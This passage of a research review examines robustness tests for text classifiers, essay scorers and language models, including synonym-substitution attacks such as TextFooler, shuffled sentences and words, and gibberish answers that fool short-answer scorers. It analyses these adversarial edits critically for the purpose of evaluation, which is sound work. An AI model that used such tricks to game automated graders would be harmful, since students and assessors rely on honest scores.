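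It seems that much of TextFooler's success came from bad substitutes. But a similarity threshold of 0.9 also removes many good ones, because a word is closer to its own other forms than to its synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often only changed the form of a word, as when "world oil market" became "world oil marketed", and that LanguageTool didn't flag this. TFAdjusted's low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle well-chosen synonyms.

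*Double Perturbation* checked only whether people gave a sentence the same sentiment label after the swap. By this measure, 85% of original sentences and 71% of vulnerable ones kept their meaning. The measure misses changes in meaning that don't affect sentiment. But some labels may have changed only because people don't always agree about sentiment.

The difference between 85% and 71% suggests that searching for sentences in which a synonym swap changes the classifier's answer also tends to find sentences in which the swap matters to people. To create a vulnerable sentence, the search altered other words in the original until the swap changed the classifier's answer. In one case, it replaced "grease" with "musicals" in the sentence about the high school production, after which swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed the prediction.

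People also make errors when they choose substitutes. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared how people and programs changed words in reviews to fool a classifier. According to a grammar checker, the edited text had more errors than the original in 34.7% of cases for people, 22.4% for SememePSO, 37.1% for GeneticAttack and 56.5% for TextFooler. A program that introduces errors into a third of its texts therefore does about as well as a person at this task, though perhaps worse than a careful editor.

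### Substitution by a language model

A large language model can use the whole sentence as context, so it should avoid substitutes like "bailiwick" and "motorbike", but it can still change the meaning in less obvious ways. The main example is *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, which tested 23 language models on three sets of questions. These models answered questions rather than scoring texts, but their results also depend on whether the edits were valid.

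The study made two edited versions of every set. For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a suitable change, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The same model then made the change without altering the vocabulary.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, the lexical edits lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and the syntactic edits by 1.64. The lexical drop was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. The paper concludes that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence.

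The paper's example MMLU question casts doubt on whether the replacement words keep the meaning. It asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important to survival than others. The lexical version changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes the wrong options, with "Goal-setting" becoming "Objective-establishing" and "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". The syntactic version rearranges the question but leaves all four options unchanged.

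"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and the question tests whether someone knows that name. Someone who knows Maslow's work could probably still guess the answer from "Ladder of necessities", but would have to work out what the phrase meant. Llama replaced the name despite instructions to preserve specialist terms. A model that gets the edited question wrong may be relying too much on familiar words, or the edit may have removed information it needed.

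The paper reports no human check of the edits, so it is unclear how many questions have this problem. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the instructions protected the exact words of the answer. The two kinds of edit lowered scores by similar amounts there, 3.38 points for lexical edits and 2.72 for syntactic ones, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. This is what one would expect if changes to the answer options caused much of the drop on MMLU, although SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways too. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with a maximum score of 50 per case, the drops were 1.25 for lexical edits and 0.54 for syntactic ones.

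Larger models also lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and the study presents this as evidence that they were less robust on that test. Damaged questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the edits made 16.8% of the questions so unclear that every model had to guess among the four options. A model with an original accuracy of 80.4% would then lose 9.3 points, as Llama-3.3-70B did. Models with original accuracies of 58.0% and 38.8% would lose 5.5 and 2.3 points, close to the 7.0 and 2.7 points that the two models with those accuracies lost. This doesn't prove that the questions were damaged, because models that relied on familiar wording could also show a similar pattern. A model that was mostly guessing to begin with has little accuracy to lose, so a bigger loss doesn't show that a bigger model is less robust.

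Romanou and colleagues found much smaller effects when GPT-4o reworded the questions, averaging over six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. When the models received no worked examples, lexical paraphrasing lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average score by 0.83 points. Seven of their eight models lost less than a point or improved, while GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 4.83. Averaging doesn't easily explain the gap, since a loss of 9.3 points on MMLU would lower the six-test average by 1.55 even if the other five scores didn't change. The two studies used different instructions and different models to do the rewording, so it's hard to identify a single cause. But at least part of a model's apparent sensitivity to synonyms seems to depend on who or what chose them.

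A language model is therefore a better source of substitutes than the automatic attacks, but its edits need checking too. Models do worse on this rewritten version of MMLU, but to attribute the drop to reliance on surface words, someone would have to show that people who know the subject can answer the edited questions as well as the originals.

### The kinds of loss

Bad substitutions cause six main kinds of loss, and which of them matter depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

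| Kind of loss | Example | What it harms | What it usually leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | "analyzed his blood" → "analyzed his lineage" | Factual content, writing quality, often sentiment | Topic, if only a few words change |
| Wrong grammar | "IBM to hire" → "IBM to hires" | Writing quality | Topic, sentiment, most factual content |
| Lost technical term | "hierarchy of needs" → "ladder of necessities" | Factual content, evidence of subject knowledge | Sentiment |
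| Broken collocation | "a quick look" → "a fast look" | Writing quality | Topic, sentiment, factual content |
| Changed register | "cardiovascular problems" → "cardiovascular woes" | Writing quality, tone | Topic, factual content |
| Changed strength | "major problems" → "enormous problems" | Sentiment, factual content where degree matters | Topic |

Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word cause the broadest problems, because they can make a statement false or meaningless. They sometimes leave sentiment intact, so a negative film review is still negative if "ride" becomes "motorbike". But the sentiment is lost when the replaced word expresses the opinion. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which turns praise into a remark about size.

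Wrong grammar matters most in essay scoring, where a model should probably take marks off for "IBM to hires". A grader of factual content can usually ignore such errors, although a changed tense may alter the stated time of an event.

In short-answer grading, losing a technical term can justify a lower mark, because the term may have earned the mark. Replacing a term with a similar one, as with "arthritis" and "bursitis", is worse because it changes the claim.

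A collocation is a habitual combination of words. "Quick" and "fast" can both mean brief and hurried, but English speakers say "a quick look", not "a fast look". A synonym with the right sense can therefore still sound wrong, and a check for entailment won't catch the error because the two phrases mean much the same thing.

Changes of register are harmless to most classifiers, but they can change the correct label when the classifier detects style. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label from "modern" to "early modern".

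A replacement word that is stronger or weaker than the original affects any score that measures degree. A sentiment scorer that rates text from 1 to 10 could reasonably change its score when "good" becomes "superb", but one that only labels text positive or negative should keep the same label. Strength can also be part of a factual claim, as when a doctor has to distinguish a mild reaction from a severe one.

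The question put to human checkers should therefore match what the model is meant to measure. Asking whether an edit preserves the meaning would catch "lineage" but probably not "a fast look". For an essay scorer, a tester could ask experienced graders to mark both versions without telling them which is the original. For a topic classifier, the tester need only ask people which topic the edited text belongs to, and many edits that would fail the graders' check would pass this one.

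## When does shuffling sentences keep the meaning?

Sentence shuffling leaves every sentence exactly as the author wrote it, so it can't introduce a wrong synonym or an ungrammatical verb. It keeps the meaning of the whole text only if the order of the sentences conveys nothing that the score depends on. A list of opening hours meets this condition, but most stories don't, and neither do essays, because graders take the order into account.

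### The procedure

A program splits the text into sentences, shuffles them so that every order is equally likely, and joins them up again. If it ends a sentence at every full stop, it will cut "Dr. Patel agreed" in two, and the edited text will contain broken sentences as well as moved ones. If the original has paragraph breaks, the program should put them back in the same places so that the layout doesn't change along with the order.

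The program should also reject any shuffle that reproduces the original text. A text of n sentences has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so a random shuffle has a 1/n! chance of leaving it unchanged. That chance is negligible for a ten-sentence essay but one in six for a three-sentence answer, and an unchanged score on an unchanged text doesn't show how the model responds to shuffling. *BBScore* (2023) presents a measure of coherence (how well the sentences connect into an ordered whole) and excludes shuffled copies that match the original from its tests.

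A single shuffle may damage a text unusually little or unusually badly, so a tester should make several with different random seeds and average the results. A three-sentence answer has only five other orders, so a program can try them all. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, made ten shuffled versions of each essay. They used only high-scoring essays, which they assumed were coherent, since shuffling an incoherent essay makes less difference.

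### How much order a shuffle removes

Two sentences form a link if the second directly follows the first in the original, so a text of n sentences has n − 1 links. To count the orders that keep a particular link, treat its two sentences as glued together. That leaves n − 1 items, which can stand in (n − 1)! orders, out of n! in all. The link therefore survives with probability (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n, and the average number of surviving links is

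(n − 1) × 1/n = (n − 1)/n

This is less than one link, however long the text. Five sentences keep an average of 0.8 of their 4 links, and 20 sentences keep 0.95 of their 19. (Rejecting the original order lowers the averages slightly.)

Testers can limit the damage from shuffling, for example by moving larger units. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reordered Agatha Christie's detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in blocks of four sentences, which keeps about three in four links between neighbouring sentences but breaks up the plot. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a method for detecting machine-written text, shuffles sentences but keeps the paragraphs in order, which preserves the larger organisation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, reorder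 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences to test whether a coherence measure responds more as the damage grows.

Another way to limit the shuffling is to keep the first or last sentence in place. In one version of its test, *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) shuffles everything except the last line of a story or dialogue, then measures how well a language model predicts that line. The last line is the same in the original and shuffled texts, so any difference in how well the model predicts it must come from the order of the preceding lines. In an essay, keeping the introduction and conclusion in place limits the test to the body.

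The usual measure of disorder is Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for the original order to −1 for its exact reverse. Lapata (2006), in *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, gives the formula as

τ = 1 − 2S / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of sentences and S is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one order into the other. A full random shuffle has an average τ of 0.

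Tau and the number of surviving links can make the same edit look very different. The table shows the averages for a text of 20 sentences in four paragraphs of five.

| Edit | Links kept, out of 19 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the sentences | 0.95 | 0 |
| Shuffle the sentences inside each paragraph | 3.3 | 0.79 |
| Shuffle the paragraphs as whole blocks | 16.75 | 0.21 |

Shuffling sentences within paragraphs separates most of them from the sentence they followed but moves none of them far, so the edit looks mild if judged by τ alone. Shuffling whole paragraphs breaks few of these links, even though it moves many sentences a long way. Testers should therefore report both τ and the share of links broken, or at least say whether they shuffled whole paragraphs or the sentences within them.

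### What order carries

A shuffled text has the same length as the original, the same words in the same numbers, and the same grammar inside each sentence. A model that only counts words therefore can't respond to the edit at all. What can change is anything that a reader works out from one sentence's position relative to another. Take this text of five sentences:

(1) The shop opened at nine. (2) The shop sold maps and old books. (3) Anna was the manager. (4) Ruth helped on Saturdays. (5) She stole forty pounds from the till.

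Swapping sentences 1 and 2 changes nothing that matters. Swapping sentences 3 and 4 gives "Ruth helped on Saturdays. Anna was the manager. She stole forty pounds from the till," which makes Anna the thief instead of Ruth. Each edit swaps one pair of neighbouring sentences, so τ is 0.8 for both. τ measures how far the sentences have moved, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

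If a reader takes "she" to be the woman named most recently, 40 of the 120 possible orders make Ruth the thief and 40 make Anna the thief. In the other 40, "she" appears before either woman is named. A topic classifier should give all 120 versions the same label, but if a model checks the text for the claim "Ruth stole money", its label should depend on the order.

Connectives cause a similar problem. In "The bridge was unsafe. Therefore the council closed the bridge," the word "therefore" refers to the first sentence. If a shuffle puts "The mayor liked cycling" right before the second sentence, the text wrongly implies that the council closed the bridge because the mayor liked cycling.

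Readers also infer causes from the order of events. Swapping "She took pills" and "She fell ill" can change whether the pills seem to be the cause of the illness or the treatment for it. Dates can prevent this confusion, so a chronicle with a year in every sentence keeps its meaning under shuffling much better than a story does.

The order of a claim and its support is more flexible, because a reason can come before or after the conclusion. "Schools should open later. Teenagers fall asleep late" works in either order. But shuffling can obscure the connection by moving the two sentences apart. In an essay with three claims, this reason may end up beside a claim about school meals, where it looks irrelevant.

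When one sentence contrasts with another or concedes a point, their order affects emphasis. "The acting was weak. Still, the film moved me" is favourable overall. If the sentences are swapped, "still" has nothing before it to contrast with and the review ends on a complaint, so a reader might reasonably think it less favourable, although it contains the same two opinions.

Sentences that depend on their neighbours are common even in plain factual prose. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators whether sentences from Wikipedia could stand alone. In the largest part of their data, 11,290 sentences, 31% could stand alone unedited, 60% needed small edits such as replacing "she" with a full name, and 9% depended too heavily on their context for a small edit to help. The sample excluded the opening sentences of articles and plot summaries. In a pilot study,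 sentences from news and literary texts were substantially harder to separate from their context.

Shuffling wouldn't necessarily damage all of that 69% of sentences, because the missing context is still somewhere in the shuffled text and a reader can often find it. One of Choi and colleagues' examples is "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", from an article about Croatia's football team. The article offers only one plausible team, so "their" is clear wherever the sentence lands. In an article comparing two teams, the same sentence would become ambiguous.

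Order still matters when no pronouns or connectives link a text's sentences. Lapata took eight texts of eight sentences each, mostly news reports, replaced pronouns that referred to other sentences with the names they stood for, and avoided texts with connectives such as "but" and "therefore". She asked 179 people to rate how easy different orders were to understand, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.35 for orders closest to the original to 3.97 for those closest to its reverse. In a second experiment, 32 people read the texts one sentence at a time. They took 5.8 seconds per sentence when the order was close to the original and 7.3 seconds when it was badly disordered.

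An average of 3.97 is near the middle of the scale, so people could still follow much of what these texts reported, although shuffling had made them harder to read. That would justify a lower mark for organisation, but not necessarily for factual content.

### Shuffling words is a different test

Shuffling the words within a sentence usually breaks its grammar and often changes its meaning. "Ruth helped on Saturdays" might become "Saturdays Ruth on helped", and "The dog bit the man" might become "The man bit the dog", which is grammatical but false. A drop in score after word shuffling could be a response to bad grammar, so it is weak evidence that the model follows the connections between sentences.

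Liu and colleagues applied word shuffling and sentence shuffling to the same passages and measured the effect on perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Word shuffling shifted it by 46.9 times the ordinary variation between samples of human writing, sentence shuffling by 7.4 times, and harmless paraphrasing by 1.4 times.

Programs sometimes combine sentence shuffling with word shuffling. *Luminol-AIDetect*, for example, shuffles words when a text has only one sentence. This may suit a detector, but when testing scoring models it would give one-sentence answers a much harsher test than the rest, so it is better to leave them out.

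### The opposite use in coherence research

Coherence researchers have long shuffled sentences to damage a text. They give a model the original and a shuffled copy, and the model passes if it scores the original higher. This makes it a sensitivity test, and a model that guessed would be right half the time.

The best-known version of the shuffling test comes from Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*. Later papers often credit them with introducing the test, but their paper describes the method as already widely used and cites work from 2003 and 2004. They made up to 20 shuffled copies of each text in two collections, one of news reports about earthquakes and one of official reports on aircraft accidents.

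Their model turns a text into a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. Each cell records whether that person or thing is the sentence's subject, its object, in another role, or absent. In a coherent text, a few columns tend to be well filled, because successive sentences keep mentioning the same people or things. The model learns which patterns from one row to the next are typical of original texts. It ranked the original above a shuffled copy in 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs. When they trained it on earthquakes and tested it on accidents, it did so in only 67.0% of pairs, because much of what it had learned was specific to one kind of report.

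The shuffling test assumes that a text's original order is better than a random one. This is a safe assumption on average, but not for every text. Barzilay and Lapata note that a text often has many coherent orders. They never had the model rank two shuffled copies against each other, because they had no way of knowing which was better.

Barzilay and Lapata found that programs for working out which expressions refer to the same thing were close to random on shuffled text. They therefore ran such a program on the originals and kept its answers when they shuffled the sentences. This gave their model information about who "she" was that a human reader might not be able to work out from the shuffled copy.

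A model that is good at spotting shuffled text may still be bad at judging coherence in general. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) tested five models on *Wall Street Journal* articles. The best model picked out the original 93.19% of the time, but the figure fell to 67.29% when only one group of three sentences was shuffled. The same models then had to choose between human and machine translations of news. People largely agreed that the human translations were more coherent, but the best model from the first test chose them only 43.36% of the time, worse than guessing.

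In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language model, to tell original articles from shuffled ones. After less than ten minutes of training, it was right 97.8% of the time, a record for the test. They argue that it had probably learned to recognise signs of shuffling, which is easier than judging coherence. For example, a text that opens with "He also denied the charge" has almost certainly been shuffled, and a model can learn to spot this without learning how an argument develops.

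Their remedy is to test models that have never trained on shuffled text. A language model like GPT-2 can take the test without special training, because it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Adding up the logarithms gives a score for the whole text:

log P(S) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The version with the lower total is treated as the shuffled one. The medium-sized GPT-2 did well at this, so Laban and colleagues made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences and keeping the order within each block. They cut long texts to 20 sentences. The second column of the table gives the average number of links that would remain in a 20-sentence text, and the other columns give the percentage of correct choices.

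| Sentences per block | Links kept, out of 19 | People, news | GPT-2, news | GPT-2, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 76.9 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 66.1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 96.0 | 87.4 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 16.75 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 53.8 |

Shuffling blocks of five sentences breaks only two or three links between neighboring sentences, so a model that scores each sentence mainly by the one before it has few breaks to detect. People were about as accurate on blocks of three to five sentences as on smaller ones, but took 40% longer.

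The paper's summary contrasts human accuracy of about 95% with a fall from 94% to 78% for the model. That exaggerates the gap, because the model's figures are averages over news, legal texts and Reddit stories, while people read only the news. On news in blocks of five, people scored 94.0% and the model 85.3%. The human readers were also an unusual group, the paper's own authors and a hired proofreader. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its scores don't show how current models would perform. The design is still useful because a tester can vary the block size to find out whether a scoring model responds only to bad joins between neighbouring sentences or also to the order of larger parts.

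A shuffle test for coherence also needs a harmless edit for comparison. Liu and colleagues count a measure as detecting the damage only if it responds more to shuffling than to a paraphrase of the same passages. One measure they tried, MAUVE, compares a collection of texts with a collection of human writing. When it used GPT-2 to represent the texts, it shifted by 24.5 after a full shuffle and by 27.3 after the paraphrase, so it was responding to change of any kind rather than to lost coherence in particular.

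### When a shuffle is a fair test

Shuffling is a fair invariance test if the correct score is the same for any sentence order. Topic labels nearly always meet this condition. Scores for factual content meet it when each sentence states an independent fact and names what it refers to. The accident reports in Barzilay and Lapata's collection come closer to meeting this standard than the earthquake stories, because they tend to repeat "the pilot", while the earthquake stories switch between "the same area", "the remote region" and "the site".

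Shuffling keeps the meaning of some lists, such as the ingredients of a recipe, but not of lists that are sequences, such as the recipe's steps. A list of reasons may also run from most to least important, and shuffling it would lose that ranking.

Logic puzzles are the clearest case of shuffling that keeps the meaning. "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true, whatever their order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to school mathematics problems. They excluded problems in which any reordering would change the answer, such as those that follow a chain of events. They left the last sentence in place, allowed small grammar fixes, and checked by hand that the answer was still correct.

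In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples what is left and changes it all into $5 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills just before the final question. The phrase "while getting home" still shows when he lost them, so the answer is still 240, but the models subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290. This is a fair test of whether models keep the same answer, although the new version is harder to follow and would deserve a lower mark as writing.

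On 220 such pairs, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Part of that drop may be because Chen, Chi and colleagues chose the orders with a program that tried one after another until a model failed. Like a searched synonym attack, this method finds harmful cases but doesn't show the effect of a typical shuffle.

Later results vary by model and task. *RiddleBench* (2025) randomly shuffled the clues in puzzles, and the accuracy of the model QwQ 32B fell by 6.70 percentage points on family relationships and 3.69 on seating plans. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*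 (2026), shuffling improved performance on one family of logic problems, possibly because the original order grouped related statements in a misleading way. An invariance test should therefore count improvements as well as declines.

Whether a shuffle is fair can depend on the reader's purpose. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of worked reasoning and asked language models to extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two large models lost no accuracy. The shuffled lines still contained the information needed to extract the answer, but a teacher would be right to reject the same lines as a proof.

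For essays, narratives and arguments, shuffling is normally a sensitivity test, so the tester has to choose an edit that makes the text worse. Many school essays give three separate reasons in three paragraphs, and swapping two of those paragraphs may do no harm. Shuffling all the sentences will almost certainly make the essay worse if it was well organised and the rubric gives marks for organisation.

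A program can screen out some unsuitable texts before an invariance test by looking for sentences that depend on their neighbours. *Detecting Context Dependence in Exercise Item Candidates Selected from Corpora* (2016) found that 16% of context-dependent sentences began with a conjunction, compared with 3% of the others. Pronouns were also more common in the dependent sentences. These clues are useful as a first filter but not sufficient, since 84% of the dependent sentences did not begin with a conjunction.

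The most direct check is to ask readers whether the shuffled text deserves the same score. A tester could take 50 texts, give the originals to one group of readers and the shuffled copies to another, and have both groups score them with the rubric the model is supposed to follow. Nobody should see both versions of the same text, because a reader who remembers the original can mentally put the shuffled sentences back in order. Readers often disagree even about an identical text, so a second reader should also score some of the originals to show how much disagreement is normal.

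If the shuffled copies score lower by more than that normal disagreement, shuffling is a sensitivity test for this rubric. If the scores match, it can serve as an invariance test, but the sample is small. Even if none of the 50 texts deserved a different score, up to about 6% of the whole collection still might, at 95% confidence.

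## What have the tests found in essay and short-answer scorers?

Essay scorers that agree closely with human graders often give an essay nearly the same grade after its sentences are shuffled. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2012, in several kinds of model. The evidence about synonyms is much weaker, because most studies either used poor substitutes or didn't ask people to grade the edited texts.

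### Shuffled essays

The early tests were about cheating. Farag and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which writing experts who had learned how the scorer e-rater worked tried to trick it into giving undeserved grades. Their most effective trick was to repeat a few good paragraphs several times. *Modeling coherence in ESOL learner texts* (Yannakoudakis and Briscoe, 2012) considers another kind of cheating, in which a student memorises well-formed sentences and writes them down in the exam whether or not they fit together.

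One scorer marked answers from an upper-intermediate English exam on a scale from 1 to 40. It used the vocabulary, grammar and errors within each sentence, but nothing that connected one sentence to the next. On 97 ordinary exam texts, its marks had a correlation of 0.741 with the official ones. The marks of senior examiners who re-marked the same texts had an average correlation of 0.796. On a set of highly marked texts and copies with their sentences shuffled, the correlation between the scorer's marks and a human expert's was only 0.08.

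Yannakoudakis and Briscoe then added a measure of coherence. For each pair of neighbouring sentences, a program finds the two words, one from each sentence, that are closest in meaning. It then averages these similarities over the n sentences of the text:

coherence = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ max sim(word in sentence i, word in sentence i + 1)

Neighbouring sentences in a well-organised text tend to share a subject, so shuffling should lower this average. With the new measure, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.40 on the special set, but only from 0.741 to 0.749 on the ordinary texts. Tests on ordinary texts alone would have shown almost no difference between the two scorers.

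The special set contained only 12 texts, so the 0.40 figure is very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.8. But unlike in most later tests, an expert had graded the shuffled versions, so nobody had to guess how many marks they should lose.

Farag and colleagues ran a much larger test on ASAP, a collection of 12,976 school essays on eight prompts that predates ASAP 2.0. They made ten shuffled copies of each of 2,081 high-scoring essays. Their scorer was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words one at a time while keeping a running memory. Their LSTM averages its output over all the words and turns the average into a grade.

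The LSTM reached a kappa of 0.739, above the usual requirement of 0.70. But it scored the original higher than a shuffled copy in only 43% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. The averaging may be part of the reason, because most words still follow the same words after a shuffle, so the average may hardly change.

To correct this, Farag and colleagues built a second network, the coherence network, which reads three sentences at a time and learns to tell original passages from shuffled ones. They trained it together with the grading network. For each shuffled essay, the coherence network's target score was zero, while the grading network's target was the original essay's grade. If the two networks' scores for an essay are far apart, the system flags the essay as suspicious and gives it zero.

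For each model, the third column of the table gives the share of pairs in which an original essay scored higher than one of its own shuffled copies. The last column gives the share when the original could be paired with a shuffled copy of any essay in the test set.

| Model | Kappa on ordinary essays | Beat its own copies | Beat any shuffled essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM scorer | 0.739 | 43.0% | 47.3% |
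| Entity grid | – | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Coherence network alone | – | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| Both networks together | 0.724 | 77.0% | 77.7% |

Simply training the grading network to give shuffled essays a zero lowered its kappa on ordinary essays to 0.449, partly because it learned to give too many zeros.

The combined system had seen shuffled essays in training, so it may have learned to recognise signs of shuffling rather than coherence in general, as Laban and colleagues argue about similar models. It also wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the real essays, a low rate that would still give about 50 students in a collection of this size a zero for honest work.

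### Shuffled words in short answers

Short-answer scorers are supposed to give credit for correct content even when the English is clumsy, which can make them easy to fool. For *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) made 25,000 fake answers to ten questions in science and English. Some were random letters, some were strings of likely words, and 1,000 were correct student answers with their words shuffled.

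One study tested two scorers: a simple classifier that used an answer's length and the short runs of letters and words in it, and a neural network. A fake answer counted as accepted if it scored above zero. The classifier rejected 77% of the fakes on average and the network only 53%, although the network agreed better with human graders on real answers (a kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.67). In the worst case, a scorer accepted 60% of the answers with shuffled words.

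Some of these answers may have deserved more than zero. Ding and colleagues would reject "bamboo Pandas eat like to", but a teacher who only wanted to know what pandas eat might give it a mark. Shuffling does more damage to longer answers. One question asked how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons, and a shuffled answer to it no longer shows which animal eats what.

One simple scorer gave full marks to the random letters "nswvtnvakgxpm", apparently because they contain letter pairs such as "kg" that are common in correct answers to that question. The scorer used letter pairs so that it could recognise misspellings such as "bambboo" for "bamboo".

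Ding and colleagues removed single words and runs of letters from the simple scorer's features, and it then rejected all the fakes of most types. But it agreed less with human graders on real answers, because it handles misspellings worse without these features. Adding shuffled answers to the training data gave the best balance, with the scorer rejecting most of the fakes and losing the least accuracy on real answers. A separate filter for answers made up mostly of non-words also worked well, but it caught about 3.6% of real answers.

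### A toolkit that treats both edits as damage

Kabra and colleagues applied synonym substitution and sentence shuffling to the same essays. They edited 2,600 answers from all eight ASAP prompts and ran them through five scorers:

- EASE, an open-source program that uses hand-chosen features, such as the overlap between the essay's words and the question's
- LSTM-MoT, the same design that Farag and colleagues tested
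- SkipFlow, a neural network designed to follow how ideas connect over the course of an essay
- Memory-Nets, which compares an essay with stored examples of each grade
- a scorer that combines BERT with hand-chosen features, and whose design uses essays with shuffled paragraphs as training examples

The synonym edit replaced one random word in each sentence, excluding stop words, with a WordNet synonym. Sentences in these answers average between 17 and 24 words, so the edit changed only about 4% to 6% of the text.

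They treat both edits as damage, so the score should fall. Four of their measures show whether it does:

- N_pos is the share of answers whose score rises, f(r′) > f(r).
- N_neg is the share whose score falls, f(r′) < f(r).
- μ_pos and μ_neg are the average sizes of the rises and falls, as percentages of the score range.

Counting rises and falls separately is a good idea, because an average change of zero could mean either that no score changed or that large rises and falls cancelled out.

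EASE, SkipFlow and Memory-Nets raised the scores of more than half the answers across the synonym, shuffling and grammar-breaking edits combined. SkipFlow's result is surprising because the network was designed to capture coherence. LSTM-MoT did best, lowering 89% of the scores, with a μ_neg of 23%.

That result is hard to reconcile with the one from Farag and colleagues, whose LSTM of the same design did no better than guessing on shuffled essays. Kabra and colleagues' other tests suggest a possible explanation. LSTM-MoT also lowered about 91% of scores when they added sentences to an answer, and about 91% when they deleted some. It took off about a quarter of the score range whatever the edit, so it may not have been responding to the damage at all. For example, the program might have processed the edited texts differently from the originals. Testing a harmless edit would have helped to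 check this, because a scorer that was detecting damage should have left those scores unchanged.

After deletions, Memory-Nets raised 54% of the scores, by an average of 30% of the range, and lowered most of the others by 22%. It was clearly sensitive to the edits, but whether a score rose or fell was close to random.

The expected fall in score after shuffling is also more doubtful for some ASAP prompts than others. Four of the eight prompts ask students about a passage they have read, and the answers average between four and eight sentences. In one example, a student explains how the setting affected a cyclist, giving the heat, the hills and the lack of living creatures as reasons. The shuffled version opens with "Another reason", which is bad writing, but it still gives all three reasons. A grader checking only whether the student understood the passage could fairly give it the same mark.

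The synonym edits vary in quality too. In an essay about computers, the program changed "many" to "numerous", which is fine, but it also changed "computers" to "server", which doesn't fit in a sentence about what life would be like without computers. LSTM-MoT raised this essay's score from 9 to 10 on a scale from 2 to 12. That was probably a mistake, but it's harder to tell because people didn't grade the edited essay.

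### What human graders did

Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people to compare human scores with the models' scores. Some participants saw the original answer with its score and then graded the edited version, while the others graded both. For shuffled answers, 68.6% of people scored the answer lower than the original and 14.5% scored it higher. The average drop was 24.2%. The most common reasons for a lower score were poor transitions, organisation and relevance.

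Just over two thirds of people lowered the score when sentences were shuffled, which supports using shuffling as a sensitivity test for essays. Many more, 91.3%, lowered it for broken grammar, and the average drop was 39.5%. A scorer that copied human graders would therefore penalise shuffling less than bad grammar, and would not penalise some shuffled answers at all. By this standard, Farag and colleagues' system is far too harsh in giving shuffled essays a zero.

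The survey may overstate how much shuffling matters, because every participant could compare the two versions. A teacher who saw only the shuffled version might find it slightly disorganised and deduct fewer marks.

The table of survey results covers eight kinds of edit, but not synonym substitution. The paper says that people would see the new words as misused, but gives no figure for whether they would lower the score, or by how much. A scorer that leaves the score unchanged after one careful replacement per sentence may be doing what a teacher would do. The paper also says that no participant thought any edit improved an answer, but its own table shows that 14.5% of people preferred the shuffled version.

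Kabra and colleagues also tried to improve the scorers by training them on damaged essays. They chose five kinds of edit from the survey and set each damaged essay's target score to the original score minus the average drop in human raters' scores. The training data contained equal numbers of original and damaged essays.

The gains were marginal, and the paper reports that N_pos rose after this training. By the paper's definition, a higher N_pos means that more damaged essays got higher scores than their originals. Training on damaged texts worked better for Farag and colleagues, who used a separate network to detect the damage, and for Ding and colleagues, whose fakes were much cruder.

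### A few influential words

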